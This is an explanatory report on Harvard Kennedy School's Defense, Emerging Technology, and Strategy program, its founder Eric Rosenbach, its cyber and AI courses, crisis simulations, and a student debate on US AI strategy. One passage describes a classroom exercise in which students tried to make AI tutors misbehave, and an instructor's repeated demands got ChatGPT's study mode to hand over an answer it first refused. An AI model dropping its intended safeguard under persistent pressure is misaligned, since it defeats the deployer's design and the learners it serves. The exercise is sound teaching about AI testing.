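# How Harvard Kennedy School's Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy Program Teaches Cyber, AI and Defense Policy

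## What is the DETS program, and whom does it teach?

The Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy Program (DETS) is a research and training program at Harvard University. It works on defense policy, on new technologies that matter to armed forces, artificial intelligence among them, and on how governments carry out their strategies. Eric Rosenbach, a former chief of staff to the US secretary of defense, founded DETS in the summer of 2023 and became its director. He also teaches a graduate course, short programs for working officials and managers, and online courses. DETS itself has run a ten-month fellowship for military officers and civilian officials. In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would stop sending officers to Harvard. (The US Department of Defense has used the name Department of War since September 2025; "the Pentagon" covers both.)

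DETS is part of the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs at Harvard Kennedy School, the university's graduate school of public policy. The Kennedy School awards master's degrees in public policy and public administration. The Belfer Center is a research center that awards no degrees, but much of the school's work on security, diplomacy, the environment and technology policy takes place there, according to Harvard Magazine's *Ashton Carter Returns to Kennedy School* (2017). When the Center marked its fiftieth anniversary in 2023, it had about twenty projects, on subjects from the Arctic to nuclear weapons, and DETS was the newest of its security programs.

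### Founding and mission

Rosenbach co-directed the whole Belfer Center until the summer of 2023. Meghan O'Sullivan took over as director that July, and he started DETS at about the same time. According to the Belfer Center's *Annual Report 2023*, he meant the program to produce research that policymakers could use, provide advanced training, and bring together policymakers, military leaders and technologists. The Center wanted Kennedy School students to become leaders in policy and strategy who also understood technology, and it treated the need for such people as self-evident.

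The program's formal mission is to advance knowledge about problems where security and emerging technology meet, and to prepare future leaders for public service in those fields. Teaching is therefore part of its purpose alongside research, at least on paper. The Belfer Center describes its own mission in nearly the same words, with a wider list of subjects.

The Belfer Center's program page, *Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy*, lists three focus areas. Defense policy covers questions such as the future of European security arrangements and how to defend Taiwan. Emerging technology covers space, AI, autonomous systems, digital currencies and synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms). Public-sector strategy execution covers carrying out plans.

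Much of the teaching on AI falls under emerging technology. "Military AI" means AI that armed forces use for tasks such as intelligence, planning, cyber operations and weapons. Autonomous systems are machines that can act without step-by-step human control. They include autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. Cybersecurity is not on the Center's list of emerging technologies, which is odd given Rosenbach's background, possibly because the Belfer Center already had a separate Cyber Project when he founded DETS.

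### Why a defense program teaches execution

Strategy execution, the least familiar of the three areas, is the work of turning a chosen plan into results by assigning tasks, finding people and money, and checking whether anything has changed. The Belfer Center's reason for including it is that well-conceived strategies, especially technology strategies, too often "fail because of poor implementation." If that is right, officials who understand AI and can write sensible policy on it also need to know how to carry that policy out.

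In a Harvard Online (2023) article about his course on execution, Rosenbach recalled a White House Situation Room meeting on the US response to Ebola, which he worked on as an assistant secretary of defense. He was shocked that the president had to push cabinet members to consider small matters of execution that they had overlooked, and he decided that he needed to teach the subject to future public leaders.

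The story supports the general point that senior people neglect implementation. It is weaker evidence for the narrower claim about technology, because Ebola was a public health emergency and Rosenbach told the story to explain a course that Harvard was selling. The claim about technology probably comes more from his years at the Pentagon, where he worked on getting new technology into a very large organization.

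The classroom teaching of execution also covers how to form a strategy. In Harvard Online's *Strategy Execution for Public Leadership Syllabus* (2022), students define and formulate a strategy early on, using the case of women in the US military. Teaching the two together makes some sense, because a badly framed goal is hard to carry out even with good management.

### Rosenbach's career

Rosenbach began his career as an Army intelligence officer and commanded a telecommunications intelligence unit. According to his Harvard Kennedy School profile, he also led a team that worked closely with the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, to support US commanders in Bosnia and Kosovo. He holds a law degree from Georgetown and a master's in public policy from the Kennedy School, where he now teaches.

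Rosenbach worked on the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, where he led oversight of the intelligence agencies' counterterrorism programs. He also advised Senator Chuck Hagel on national security. He was the Belfer Center's executive director from 2007 to 2010, according to *Eric Rosenbach*, a biography from his literary agency, Carnicelli Literary Management. He was also chief security officer of a large European telecommunications firm and led cybersecurity work at a global management consultancy, according to RSA Conference's speaker biography, *Eric Rosenbach*. This business experience helps explain why a former defense official teaches managers in private companies about cyber risk.

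His Pentagon career ran from 2011 to 2017, and the Belfer Center's profile dates each post:

- From 2011 to 2014 he was deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy and led the department's cybersecurity strategy.
- In 2014 and 2015 he was assistant secretary, a post that requires Senate confirmation. His responsibilities included cyber, space, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and military help to civil authorities.
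- From 2015 to 2017 he was chief of staff to Ash Carter, President Obama's last secretary of defense, and advised him on the war against ISIS, the shift of US attention toward Asia, and Russia.

As chief of staff, he also helped to build two offices that bear directly on what he teaches. The Defense Digital Service brought software specialists into the Pentagon to work on its technical problems. The Defense Innovation Unit buys commercial technology for military use faster than the ordinary purchasing system can. His Harvard faculty profile credits him with "establishing and managing" both, while the advertisement for *Leadership in Emerging Technology*, one of his executive programs at Harvard Kennedy School, calls him "the visionary behind" the Defense Innovation Unit. The profile's wording is the safer guide to his role, since both offices took shape under Carter.

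Carter left office in January 2017 and became director of the Belfer Center, and Rosenbach joined him as co-director. The three focus areas of DETS closely match Rosenbach's career. He had made defense policy, set up offices to bring in technology, and spent two years making sure a secretary's decisions were carried out.

### The Defense Project and the Cyber Project

Before 2023, Rosenbach was already running much of what became DETS. The Belfer Center's Defense Project covered defense policy and housed the National Security Fellowship, the ten-month program for officers. The center's annual report for 2021 names Rosenbach as the project's director, with one coordinator. The project aimed to educate future national security leaders and to explain how civilian officials and uniformed commanders work together. It hosted 34 speakers that year, many by video because of the pandemic, and had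 17 fellows in 2020–21.

DETS took over the Defense Project's fellowship along with its subjects, so officers who arrived in the fall of 2023 joined a fellowship older than the program. The Center's 2023 report repeats the 2021 description of the fellowship almost word for word. DETS added an emphasis on emerging technology and work on strategy execution.

The Cyber Project is less closely connected to DETS than the Defense Project is. It studied how developments in cybersecurity would shape international conflict, and Rosenbach was its principal investigator. Its executive director, Lauren Zabierek, left in early 2023 for the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. In its report for 2023, the Center listed the Cyber Project and DETS separately and named only the Defense Project as a source of DETS's subjects. So it would be wrong to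 say that DETS absorbed the Cyber Project, although DETS researchers have since published on cybersecurity.

An early brochure, Harvard Kennedy School's *Cybersecurity*, presents an executive program on cyber policy and technology as an extension of the Cyber Project. The program, which is not a DETS program, still has its own Harvard Kennedy School page, also titled *Cybersecurity*, but Jim Waldo, a Harvard professor, now introduces it, and Rosenbach is one of thirteen people on the faculty list.

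### Staff, fellows and the question of who is in charge

DETS started small, with a 2023 staff of Rosenbach, an executive assistant and a program coordinator. In its first calendar year, the program counted 13 research products and 14 events with senior practitioners, and the National Security Fellows led another 18 events for the Kennedy School community. Speakers in the first years included General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, and Admiral Christopher Grady, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A student who attended Grady's session wrote that the group discussed AI agents and ways to align AI with human aims.

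The program has also recruited fellows from the Defense Department, where Rosenbach used to work. The Belfer Center (2025) announced three DETS senior fellows for 2025–26: Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defense; Aditi Kumar, who had been second in command at the Defense Innovation Unit; and Thomas Kenney, chief executive of Tycho.AI, who has served on the Defense Science Board. People with this experience can tell students how decisions were really made. They also tend to see military technology from inside the US defense establishment, and students who want to learn from a critic of that establishment would have to look elsewhere at Harvard.

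DETS continued its research alongside the events. The main DETS item in the Belfer Center's *2025 Center-Wide Activities* is the program's first Critical and Emerging Technologies Index, which assesses technologies that affect military power. The program also published a study of Replicator, a Pentagon effort to field large numbers of autonomous systems, and its possible use in defending Taiwan.

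DETS has a confusingly similar name to another Belfer Center program, the Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy Program. Mao and Patel reported its launch in *Harvard Kennedy School Belfer Center Launches New Program On Technology*, an article for the student newspaper, the *Harvard Crimson*. That program has its own fellows and works on AI, biosecurity, energy and supply chains, so AI work at the Belfer Center can come from either program.

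Rosenbach very probably still directs DETS in late 2026, though the evidence is indirect. His Belfer profile still gave him the title in June 2026, but it may be out of date. The university's course catalogue is, since Harvard University's *Leadership in Emerging Technology* still lists him as co-director of the Belfer Center, a post he left in 2023. His Kennedy School profile is better evidence because someone has evidently revised it. It describes his service on two federal advisory boards in the past tense, while the Belfer profile lists him as still serving, and it keeps the DETS title. The Belfer Center (2026) named no successor when it introduced its new faculty and senior fellows in September, and its homepage still promoted DETS in October 2026, with a photograph of Rosenbach on a panel.

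### Four audiences

The people who learn from DETS or from Rosenbach fall into four groups, and most of them never enroll in anything that DETS runs.

| Audience | Main offering | Who runs it | Rosenbach's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree students | IGA-250, a course on emerging technology and international security | Harvard Kennedy School | Teacher |
| Visiting officers | National Security Fellowship | DETS | Director of DETS |
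| Executive participants | Leadership in Emerging Technology; Senior Executives in National and International Security | Kennedy School Executive Education | Faculty chair of both |
| Online learners | Strategy Execution for Public Leadership; a course on managing cyber risk | Harvard's online learning offices | Lead teacher; course convenor |

Rosenbach teaches degree students in a regular Kennedy School course. The course description in Harvard Kennedy School's *Eric Rosenbach* encourages international students to enroll, so the class is not meant only for future US officials. Students can also attend DETS talks, and some work as researchers on the Belfer Center's *Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy* team. In fall 2026, the student body also gained the first American Service Fellows, who have military or civilian service experience (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Welcoming the Belfer Center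 Community Back to Campus, Fall 2026*).

The National Security Fellowship is the only substantial course of study that DETS runs itself. Its fellows are officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, and civilian officials at a similar level, from the United States and its partners in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Armed forces require or sponsor professional military education as officers advance. Its senior level, called senior service college, prepares officers for strategic posts, usually through a year at a war college. The Pentagon certified the Harvard fellowship as equivalent to senior service college, so an officer could spend the year in Cambridge without falling behind in a military career.

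Executive education consists of short, paid courses that do not lead to a degree. Rosenbach chairs two of these courses. Leadership in Emerging Technology is open to military and government leaders, diplomats, company executives and entrepreneurs, and applicants need no advanced technical knowledge. The other is *Senior Executives in National and International Security*, where O'Sullivan also teaches. The Kennedy School's executive education office handles admissions for both.

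The online courses are the furthest from DETS. Harvard Online's *Strategy Execution for Public Leadership* is for leaders in government, nonprofits and education, most of whom have no connection to defense. Harvard VPAL, the university's office for advances in learning, offers the cyber risk course, which covers how to protect an organization and ends with a plan for the learner's own. However, Harvard University's catalogue page *Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs* does list the strategy course, and no others. Enrollment figures for the online courses are not available. The closest number is for a free webinar with Rosenbach, which people from 169 countries joined, according to the host of Harvard Online's *Leadership Lessons for Uncertain Times* (2024).

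## What do the cyber and emerging-technology courses teach?

Rosenbach's courses teach students to make decisions about technology, and none appears to require them to build any. Most of what Harvard has published about the courses is catalogue copy and advertising, which is better evidence of what the teachers planned than of what happened in class.

### The graduate course

IGA-250, "Emerging Tech: Security, Strategy, and Risk," is Rosenbach's course for degree students. It covers the five technologies on DETS's list, including AI and autonomous systems. According to Harvard Kennedy School's catalogue, students first gain "a basic understanding" of the technologies, their opportunities, and their technical, operational, geopolitical and legal risks. They then develop national security strategies, policy options and plans for reducing the risks. The catalogue includes no sample assignments,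 but a student might, for example, learn how digital currencies help a government evade sanctions and then propose a response.

The course concentrates on professional skills: developing a strategy, writing memos, briefing and basic financial analysis. Staff in foreign and defense ministries routinely do the first three. Financial analysis is a less obvious choice for a security course, but it fits Rosenbach's interest in execution, since officials who propose a new technology soon have to explain what it costs.

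Five technologies are a lot for one course, so "basic" probably describes students' resulting understanding accurately. No syllabus appears to be public, and the catalogue entry does not list the course's readings, its enrollment or the years Rosenbach has taught it. It is therefore impossible to tell how many class sessions deal with AI, let alone military AI.

The nearest equivalent at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is better documented. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Emerging Technology and International Security* (2024) is the syllabus of an undergraduate seminar that met twice a week and had no prerequisites. It covers drones, AI, genome editing, 3D printing and cyber warfare. Students examined how such technologies spread between states, what stops a state from acquiring them, and whether they change when and how states use force. These are social science questions, whereas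 Rosenbach's students have to recommend what a government should do.

### The executive version

Harvard sells several short programs on these subjects to working officials and managers. The fees below are the latest that the university or the school has listed.

| Program | Faculty lead | Format | Fee | Technical background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership in Emerging Technology | Rosenbach | One week on campus | $11,200 | No advanced knowledge needed |
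| Senior Executives in National and International Security | Rosenbach | One week on campus | $11,500 | None specified |
| Cybersecurity: Managing Risk in the Age of AI | Rosenbach | Eight weeks online | $3,518 | Mostly for newcomers to the subject |
| Cybersecurity: The Intersection of Policy and Technology | Jim Waldo | One week, on campus or online | $11,300 or $5,100 | No computer science needed |

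Leadership in Emerging Technology is close to a one-week version of IGA-250. It has nearly the same subtitle and covers the same five technologies, but it starts with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code. Harvard Kennedy School presents generative AI as driving advances in the other four fields. Participants then study the geopolitical, security, legal and corporate risks and look for opportunities for their own organizations. The catalogue entry for the graduate course does not mention corporate risk, but the topic makes sense here because the school wants company vice presidents for public policy to apply as well as ministers of technology.

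The school also promises "cyber incident response training," meaning practice in responding to an attack that has begun, but it is unclear how much of this participants get. An earlier version of the school's advertisement had the same learning objectives but did not mention cybersecurity. The revised version added phrases such as "cyber resilience and governance" to the ends of those objectives. The teaching may have changed as well, but the edits look more like marketing than a redesign of the week's teaching. The school describes the cyber content as non-technical management.

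The school's page lists a fee of $10,900, which covers tuition, housing, course materials and most meals. Harvard University listed the same price earlier in 2026. By December, the university's listed price was $11,200 and registration was open until March 3, so the next session is probably in spring 2027. Neither the school nor the university gives the date of the last session. The school offers applicants a draft schedule but warns that topics, speakers and their order may change.

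There is little evidence from participants. In Harvard Kennedy School's *Stay Agile in a Changing World*, a promotional page, a head of policy at Google praises the program for its in-depth perspective on geopolitical security challenges. His praise, which does not mention learning how any of the technologies work, is at least consistent with the plan for the week.

### Cyber risk as a management problem

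In his online course, Rosenbach treats a cyberattack as a business risk that managers have to handle like any other. Harvard VPAL was advertising the course by November 2017 under the title *Cybersecurity: Managing Risk in the Information Age*. Rosenbach helped design it and appears in its videos. Students complete one module a week, which takes 8 to 11 hours.

The modules follow the order in which a manager might work through cyber risk. The first, which Harvard VPAL titles "Cybersecurity risk is business risk," covers the risks that organizations face. Students then learn who carries out attacks and how, and assess which of an organization's systems, networks and data are most vulnerable. The fourth module is about leadership, the fifth about protective technology and the sixth about law and compliance. In the seventh, students review how to respond to an attack, including the legal steps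 and reports to the police. They finish by writing a risk strategy for their own organization.

Rosenbach explained the reasoning in a July 2018 webinar about the Harvard VPAL course. A company could spend all its revenue on security and still not eliminate the risk, he said, so managers have to decide how much risk they can accept and spend enough to reduce it to that level. Too much caution also does harm. The Pentagon heavily emphasizes cybersecurity, but its aircraft and advanced munitions depend on its networks, which would be useless if they were so secure that nobody could run operations on them.

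He also said the course was mostly for people without much background in cybersecurity. It began with some technical material, such as how the internet works, and the rest covered management, leadership and the human side of risk. Rosenbach thought engineers would benefit too, because of the management content. Past students included technical staff from banks and a well-known NBC television host.

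The course is now called *Cybersecurity: Managing Risk in the Age of AI*, but Harvard VPAL lists its eight modules in the same order as before, and none of their descriptions mentions AI. Harvard Online still uses the old title in its description, and enrollment there for the next session is open until February 10, 2027. Individual lessons may well be new. In 2018, Rosenbach said that the class ended with a discussion of AI and other new technologies.

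The one-week program that Waldo chairs is more technical. Harvard Kennedy School promises "a deep understanding of the technical foundations of cyberspace" and sessions on AI and quantum technology. Participants also learn threat modeling, or working out who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get in. The faculty list includes security technologist Bruce Schneier, surveillance expert Susan Landau and Rosenbach, though the school does not specify what Rosenbach teaches.

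The program's leaders were closer to the military in its early years, when it was an offshoot of the Cyber Project. Harvard Kennedy School's 2015 brochure lists Tad Oelstrom, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, as chair. The speakers included a former head of US Cyber Command, a security specialist from Google, and Waldo, then Harvard's chief technology officer. The topics that year included how hacking had turned from a hobby into a profession. Applicants did not need to know computer science, and they still don't.

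### A week for generals and ministers

Senior Executives in National and International Security has the most powerful students and probably the least teaching on technology. Harvard Kennedy School recommends it to generals, ambassadors, defense ministers, members of parliament and members of royal families. Participants typically have more than 20 years' experience in international affairs and come from over 20 countries. The school says past participants later became chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and chiefs of staff of the Army and the Air Force.

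"Cyber, AI, space, and more" is one of seven key topics, along with China, the global economy, regional security, civilian–military relations, ethics, and the news media. If the teachers divided a five-day week evenly, all the technology subjects together would get less than a day. That could still be useful, because a defense minister can act on one good session, but it is only enough time to show why AI matters and what to ask advisers about it.

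William Rapp, a retired Army major general who also chaired the National Security Fellowship, was faculty chair before Rosenbach, according to an older biography, Coursalytics' *William Rapp*. The change put a former civilian official with a background in cyber policy in charge, but no public record shows whether a larger share of the week went to technology as a result.

### The talk on autonomous weapons

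The clearest sign that Rosenbach has taught the law of military AI is a lunchtime talk in October 2023, "Killer Robots? Law and Policy of Lethal Autonomous Weapons." The Belfer Center's Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program and the Kennedy School library hosted it, and anyone could join by Zoom, according to the Center's announcement, *AI Cyber Lunch*. The organizers did not record the talk and barred attendees from recording it without written permission. Nothing public shows what he argued, or whether he thought such weapons could comply with the law of armed conflict, the international rules on whom and what armed forces may attack.

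In a 2018 webinar, he told students that the use of AI in combat was "probably a long way off" and that, under a directive Ash Carter had signed, a human had to approve every US military strike. He probably meant the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which Carter signed as deputy secretary. If so, he overstated it. The directive required that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which is a looser standard.

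Rosenbach's forecast has also aged badly. In its 2026 strategy, Harvard Kennedy School wrote that algorithms increasingly determine who is targeted in military strikes. Rosenbach had also expected AI to help cyber defenders more than attackers, mainly by spotting unusual behavior on a network, and he said states had not yet made much use of it for attack. Anyone who took the course in 2018 would need to relearn this part, but the lessons on how much risk to accept have lasted better.

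### How much technology does a policymaker need?

Rosenbach's courses rest on the assumption that policymakers can make good decisions about a technology after learning the basics. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser and now teaches at the Kennedy School, expressed a similar view in the July 2026 Harvard Gazette article *How AI may change public policy, how we lead*: "You don't need everyone to be a technical expert." But he wants everyone to have a framework for thinking about AI and a sense of its priority, because it will be central to the big policy questions.

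Sullivan's own course, IGA-550, illustrates what he means by a framework. Harvard Kennedy School describes the course as a comparison of national AI strategies, mainly those of the United States and China. Students study how both governments promote their AI industries through public investment, how they protect their lead through measures like export controls, which restrict what companies may sell abroad, and why either might accept limits on AI. They also hold structured debates and write papers from the standpoint of decision-makers. One student told the Harvard Gazette that few classes let her discuss export controls with someone who had helped shape them only months before.

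Jeremy Weinstein, the school's dean, and Sharad Goel, a computer scientist, want policy students to work more closely with the technology. In spring 2026 they taught a new course, DPI-681, whose hundred students came from every degree program. In a webinar for Harvard Kennedy School alumni that June, Weinstein said public leaders need knowledge of their policy area, an understanding of how institutions work, and "a measure of technical expertise." Students used AI assistants to write code, and the teachers assumed students would use AI on nearly every assignment.

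The course taught students to define a problem narrowly, build a tool for it, and then test whether the tool works. In the unit on education, students chose a learning problem and built an AI tutor for it. They then tried to make the tutor misbehave, and repaired it. Goel introduced the exercise by giving ChatGPT a school algebra problem in its "study mode," which is supposed to guide students without giving them the answer. He kept demanding the answer, and after a few refusals the chatbot supplied it. In another lab, students built simulated 911 callers to train emergency call takers, who often need two years or more to learn the job.

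A student who has broken a tutor in this way has learned something that is hard to learn from a briefing, which is that an AI product can behave well in a demonstration and fail when a user pushes it, and that its makers cannot easily list all the ways it might fail. This seems to be the best argument for technical depth, and it applies to defense at least as much as to schools. An officer deciding whether to trust a targeting tool does not need to program one, but does need to know what a serious test of it would look like. The school's strategy argues more broadly that a policymaker without technical knowledge "writes rules for systems they don't understand."

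But writing code with AI may teach less than it seems to. Goel said that coding assistants let his engineers work about ten times as fast, but he worries that the junior ones are not building the skills they need to use these tools well. A policy student could likewise finish the semester with a working product and little idea of why it works. Weinstein's answer is to teach the underlying science as well, and to rely on graduates who can judge what AI produces because they learned to read, write and argue without it. Neither he nor Goel offered evidence that their students go on to make better policy than Sullivan's or Rosenbach's, and collecting any would take years.

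Harvard Kennedy School recommends some programming experience for the course and asks students to buy about $20 worth of access to AI models. Others can take *The Science and Implications of Generative AI*, a shorter and less technical module on how the technology works and how to use it. Goel also chairs an $11,700 program for executives, *Leading in Artificial Intelligence*. Judging by its stated objectives, it focuses on generative AI and current disputes over regulation, labor, misinformation and intellectual property, while Rosenbach's program covers four other technologies as well as AI.

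The dispute is therefore mostly about how many people need the deeper training, and the school's plans are closer to Sullivan's answer. Over the next decade, the school aims to train 600 technologists for the public sector and 6,000 "technologically informed public leaders," or ten generalists for every specialist. But in the same strategy, it calls fluency in technology, governance and ethics the baseline for public leadership, which is much more than Sullivan asks of everyone. The school will add a technology policy concentration to its master's in public policy and is considering a separate degree.

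It has also hired two professors of AI and policy. One, Stephen Casper, arrived in summer 2026 and will teach research methods and AI governance. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper*, he is a computer scientist with a doctorate from MIT who did a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. His research covers AI safeguards and incidents in which AI causes harm. He says on his faculty page that he has never worked for big tech companies and never will. His expertise comes from research on AI systems, while Rosenbach and Sullivan draw on their years in government.

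Defense is largely missing from the hands-on teaching. The catalogue entry for DPI-681 lists education, healthcare, media and scientific innovation. When an alumnus at the June webinar brought up students who want careers in defense, Weinstein replied that the school would not pick a single sector and that the Belfer Center was working on defense technology. But Rosenbach's courses there go no further than strategies, memos and plans. Neither course's published description includes an exercise in which students build a military AI tool and try to break it, as Goel's students did with their tutors.

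## How do students practice decisions and argue about military AI?

Kennedy School students can practice high-level decisions at events outside their courses, mainly crisis simulations and formal debates. In a crisis simulation, participants play officials who must give advice or make decisions as events unfold. The best-documented simulation involving Rosenbach was about digital money and took place four years before he founded DETS. DETS has since held a student debate on AI strategy, but there is no public record of a DETS simulation about AI or cyber.

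### A missile crisis in one hour

On November 19, 2019, ten former officials and academics at the Kennedy School's forum simulated a meeting of the National Security Council, which advises the president in a crisis. The Belfer Center's Economic Diplomacy Initiative organized the event, "Digital Currency Wars." Aditi Kumar, then the Center's executive director, led the initiative with the diplomat Nicholas Burns and the economist Lawrence Summers. Rosenbach played the national security adviser and ran the meeting.

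The organizers set the crisis two years ahead, in November 2021. The Belfer Center's event brief, *Digital Currency Wars* (2020), includes the memo that the role-players received. In the scenario, China's central bank has issued a digital yuan, which accounts for 95% of domestic payments and is spreading through Southeast Asia. The payments bypass SWIFT, the messaging network for international bank transfers, which the United States uses to enforce sanctions. North Korea has been using digital yuan to buy rocket fuel and nuclear materials without the United States seeing the transactions. It then fires a missile carrying a simulated warhead over southern Japan, and the warhead survives re-entry. The CIA judges, with medium confidence, that North Korea will be able to hit the continental United States with a nuclear weapon in six to nine months.

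Students did much of the preparation. According to the Belfer Center's *Crisis Simulation Maps National Security Risks of Digital Currency*, Kumar worked for several months with faculty, staff and a student team that did the research and helped create the scenario. The role-players learned about the crisis 72 hours in advance, and students acted as their chiefs of staff, giving them background research and talking points.

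The council had an hour to produce options for the president. Rosenbach asked for an immediate response to the missile test, an assessment of the threat from the digital yuan, and a longer-term policy. Summers, playing the treasury secretary, a post he once held, said sanctions would now work only if China cooperated. Ash Carter, as defense secretary, doubted it would, because US governments had spent 30 years failing to persuade China to use its leverage over North Korea. Jennifer Fowler, as director of national intelligence, suggested pressing Chinese commercial banks, which wanted to keep doing business in America.

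While they were discussing how to strengthen SWIFT, a news bulletin on a large screen reported that hackers had stolen $3 billion through it, and intelligence agencies suspected North Korea. Neha Narula, a digital currency researcher at MIT, argued that the old system was failing and the United States should develop its own digital currency. Summers replied that an American currency would not stop other countries from using theirs. He wanted to secure SWIFT instead, and thought it would take six months.

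The council advised the president to call Xi Jinping about restraining North Korea, modernize and protect SWIFT, and explore options for a US digital currency. Its members also wanted closer work with allies. Ma reported in *Former Government Officials and Experts Engage in National Security Council Simulation* that the group proposed creating the currency, but this is probably an overstatement, because the Center's brief records little agreement on whether the country needed one.

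The memo gave the CIA's judgment about the missile "medium" confidence, but the Harvard Gazette's *Cryptocurrency and national insecurity* reports that Kumar told the council the agency had "a high degree of confidence." She may have misspoken, or the reporter may have misheard her. No published account mentions anyone at the table objecting, though in a real crisis a change like that could alter the president's decision.

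The students on the staff practiced preparing a busy superior to argue about an unfamiliar subject at short notice, a skill that junior officials need. The audience saw how senior people disagree and still produce a recommendation. But most of the people who practiced deciding had already done it for a living. Nobody played China or North Korea, so the council never had to deal with a reaction to its advice. It also spent little time on military force, reasoning that the government already had well-developed military options.

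Other simulations at the Center have given students the senior roles. *In Simulation, Kennedy Students Face Tough Choices* (2012) describes a 2012 exercise in which students and faculty played cabinet members and advisers in a crisis over possible Iranian nuclear test sites. The Center's Intelligence Project ran two simulations in 2024 with Eric Traupe, a former senior CIA official. *Belfer Center Senior Fellow Eric Traupe Brings Students Together to Experience Life* (Marquis, 2024) reports that students held the cabinet posts in the second, a two-day workshop. Each student received information specific to one department, and they had to brief each other, foreign partners and company executives. Students get much better practice this way than by watching Summers.

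### Rehearsing the worst election day

Rosenbach's election-security exercises trained people who would soon face the problem. In 2017 he launched the Defending Digital Democracy Project at the Belfer Center with Robby Mook and Matt Rhoades, who had managed Hillary Clinton's and Mitt Romney's presidential campaigns, both of which hackers had attacked. The project's largest early event, in March 2018, brought more than 120 election officials from 38 states to Cambridge, according to the Belfer Center's *Election Officials from 38 States Learn to Fortify Elections Against Attacks*.

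The format was a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their responses to a made-up emergency. The organizers send them "injects," new pieces of bad news such as strange activity on a polling site's network. Each team decides whether to alert a superior, call a security company, make a public statement or ignore the problem. Afterward, everyone reviews what happened.

In Cambridge, the officials ran elections in four fictional states and dealt with six months of problems in one hour. Hackers attacked voter lists and cell phones, while false stories about candidates and voting lines spread on social media. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Political rivals join forces to protect America's elections*, each state had a budget of $7,000 and each county $3,000, so the teams could not solve their problems with money alone. The organizers did not let journalists watch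 the exercise itself.

Graduate students again did much of the work. Caitlin Conley, an Army officer studying at MIT and the Kennedy School, led more than three dozen of them, many with military or intelligence backgrounds. Over six months, they visited state and county officials to learn about their problems and wrote security guides for campaigns and election offices. A student designing a plausible attack on a county election office has to find out how the office works, who reports to whom and what it can afford, so the students may have learned as much as the officials.

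On the second day, the officials learned to run similar exercises at home. At least one state, Idaho, did so. The Belfer Center's *D3P Helps States Increase Security for 2020 Elections* describes Idaho's first statewide training, where the project's team helped the secretary of state run a tabletop exercise for more than 120 officials.

The advice to officials was to keep paper records of votes, turn off Wi-Fi, and fill machines' USB ports with epoxy so that nobody could plug in a device. West Virginia's secretary of state, Mac Warner, said the event had taught him not to panic: "If I can't fix it, I know who to call."

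This is a reasonable account of what a tabletop exercise can teach. The Kennedy School Review article *In Guarding Democracy, Hindsight Really Will be 2020* acknowledges that such an exercise does not make a voting machine harder to hack. The article calls the exercises effective and recommends federal grants for them, but gives no evidence that officials who took part handled later attacks better than those who did not.

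### No AI simulation on record

These exercises gave Rosenbach a tested format for teaching about cyberattacks before he founded DETS, so it is a little surprising that the program has no known simulation on AI or cyber. The Belfer Center's *DETS Events* page lists 44 events, and the earliest ten, from fall 2023, were nine seminars and one "convening." An unadvertised classroom exercise is quite possible, especially in IGA-250, Rosenbach's graduate course, but nobody has published an account of one.

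The Belfer Center still holds simulations on other subjects. In April 2026, David Sanger of the New York Times led a 75-minute crisis scenario about Taiwan, which Harvard Kennedy School's *Belfer Center Spring Gathering* (2026) advertised as a look at decisions under pressure. The program for the Belfer Center's *2026 Spring Gathering* (2026) lists four Belfer experts and an Army colonel as the players. The event was Center-wide rather than specific to DETS, and its published descriptions do not mention AI.

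Other institutions have run AI crisis exercises. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* describes a half-day pilot in which participants represented governments and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and responded to cyberattacks and a possible biological attack as AI advanced rapidly. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes an exercise the institute held in Washington in April 2025 on AI risks and future conflict.

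A simulation could give students practice in judging a military AI system's warnings under pressure, which is hard to get in a seminar. Suppose a system gives a 70% probability that an enemy is about to launch missiles. A student playing the defense secretary would have ten minutes to decide whether to believe it, with an impatient general on one side and a lawyer on the other. Most people can explain in a seminar why officials should not trust such a system blindly, but it is harder to act on that when waiting also seems dangerous.

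### The debate on US AI strategy

DETS's main recorded student exercise on military AI is a debate it held with the school's Armed Forces Committee. It belongs to a series of closed-door, Oxford-style debates, in which two teams argue for and against a motion. Caleb Workman, a student who helped build the series, says in the Belfer Center's *DETS/AFC Strategic Forums Series* that most policy discussions reward agreement, and that he and his colleagues wanted a place "to challenge consensus." Workman also wrote the Belfer Center's account of the AI debate, *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, dated March 5, 2026.

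The motion asked whether current US AI strategy was sufficient to safeguard national security. The organizers defined the strategy in advance as four documents from the Trump administration:

- Executive Order 14179, from January 2025, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
- *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, which consists mainly of recommendations.
- Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, which proposes a national standard for AI policy.
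- The Department of War's AI strategy memorandum, from January 2026, which requires the military to deploy new AI models within 30 days.

Together, these documents replaced President Biden's approach, which had more safeguards. The teams had to judge whether the new strategy could prevent, deter or quickly reduce catastrophic harm from AI, with clear authority, enough resources and measurable compliance. This demanding test probably helped the opposing team.

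**Speed and safeguards.** The team defending the strategy argued that the greatest danger was falling behind a rival. The first country to develop a decisive AI capability might gain so much that the United States could not safely wait for well-designed laws, so the team preferred an imperfect strategy now to a perfect one later. It argued that export controls and independent supply chains would meanwhile deny rivals some of the benefits.

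The opposing team answered that winning a race is not a strategy. Faster development improves security only if the government knows what it needs, has the authority to act and can get the supplies. There may not be enough energy and computing power to keep up the pace. More capable models could also give many more people the practical knowledge to carry out cyberattacks or build biological and chemical weapons. The Action Plan includes defenses against these threats, but AI could improve faster than the institutions meant to govern it.

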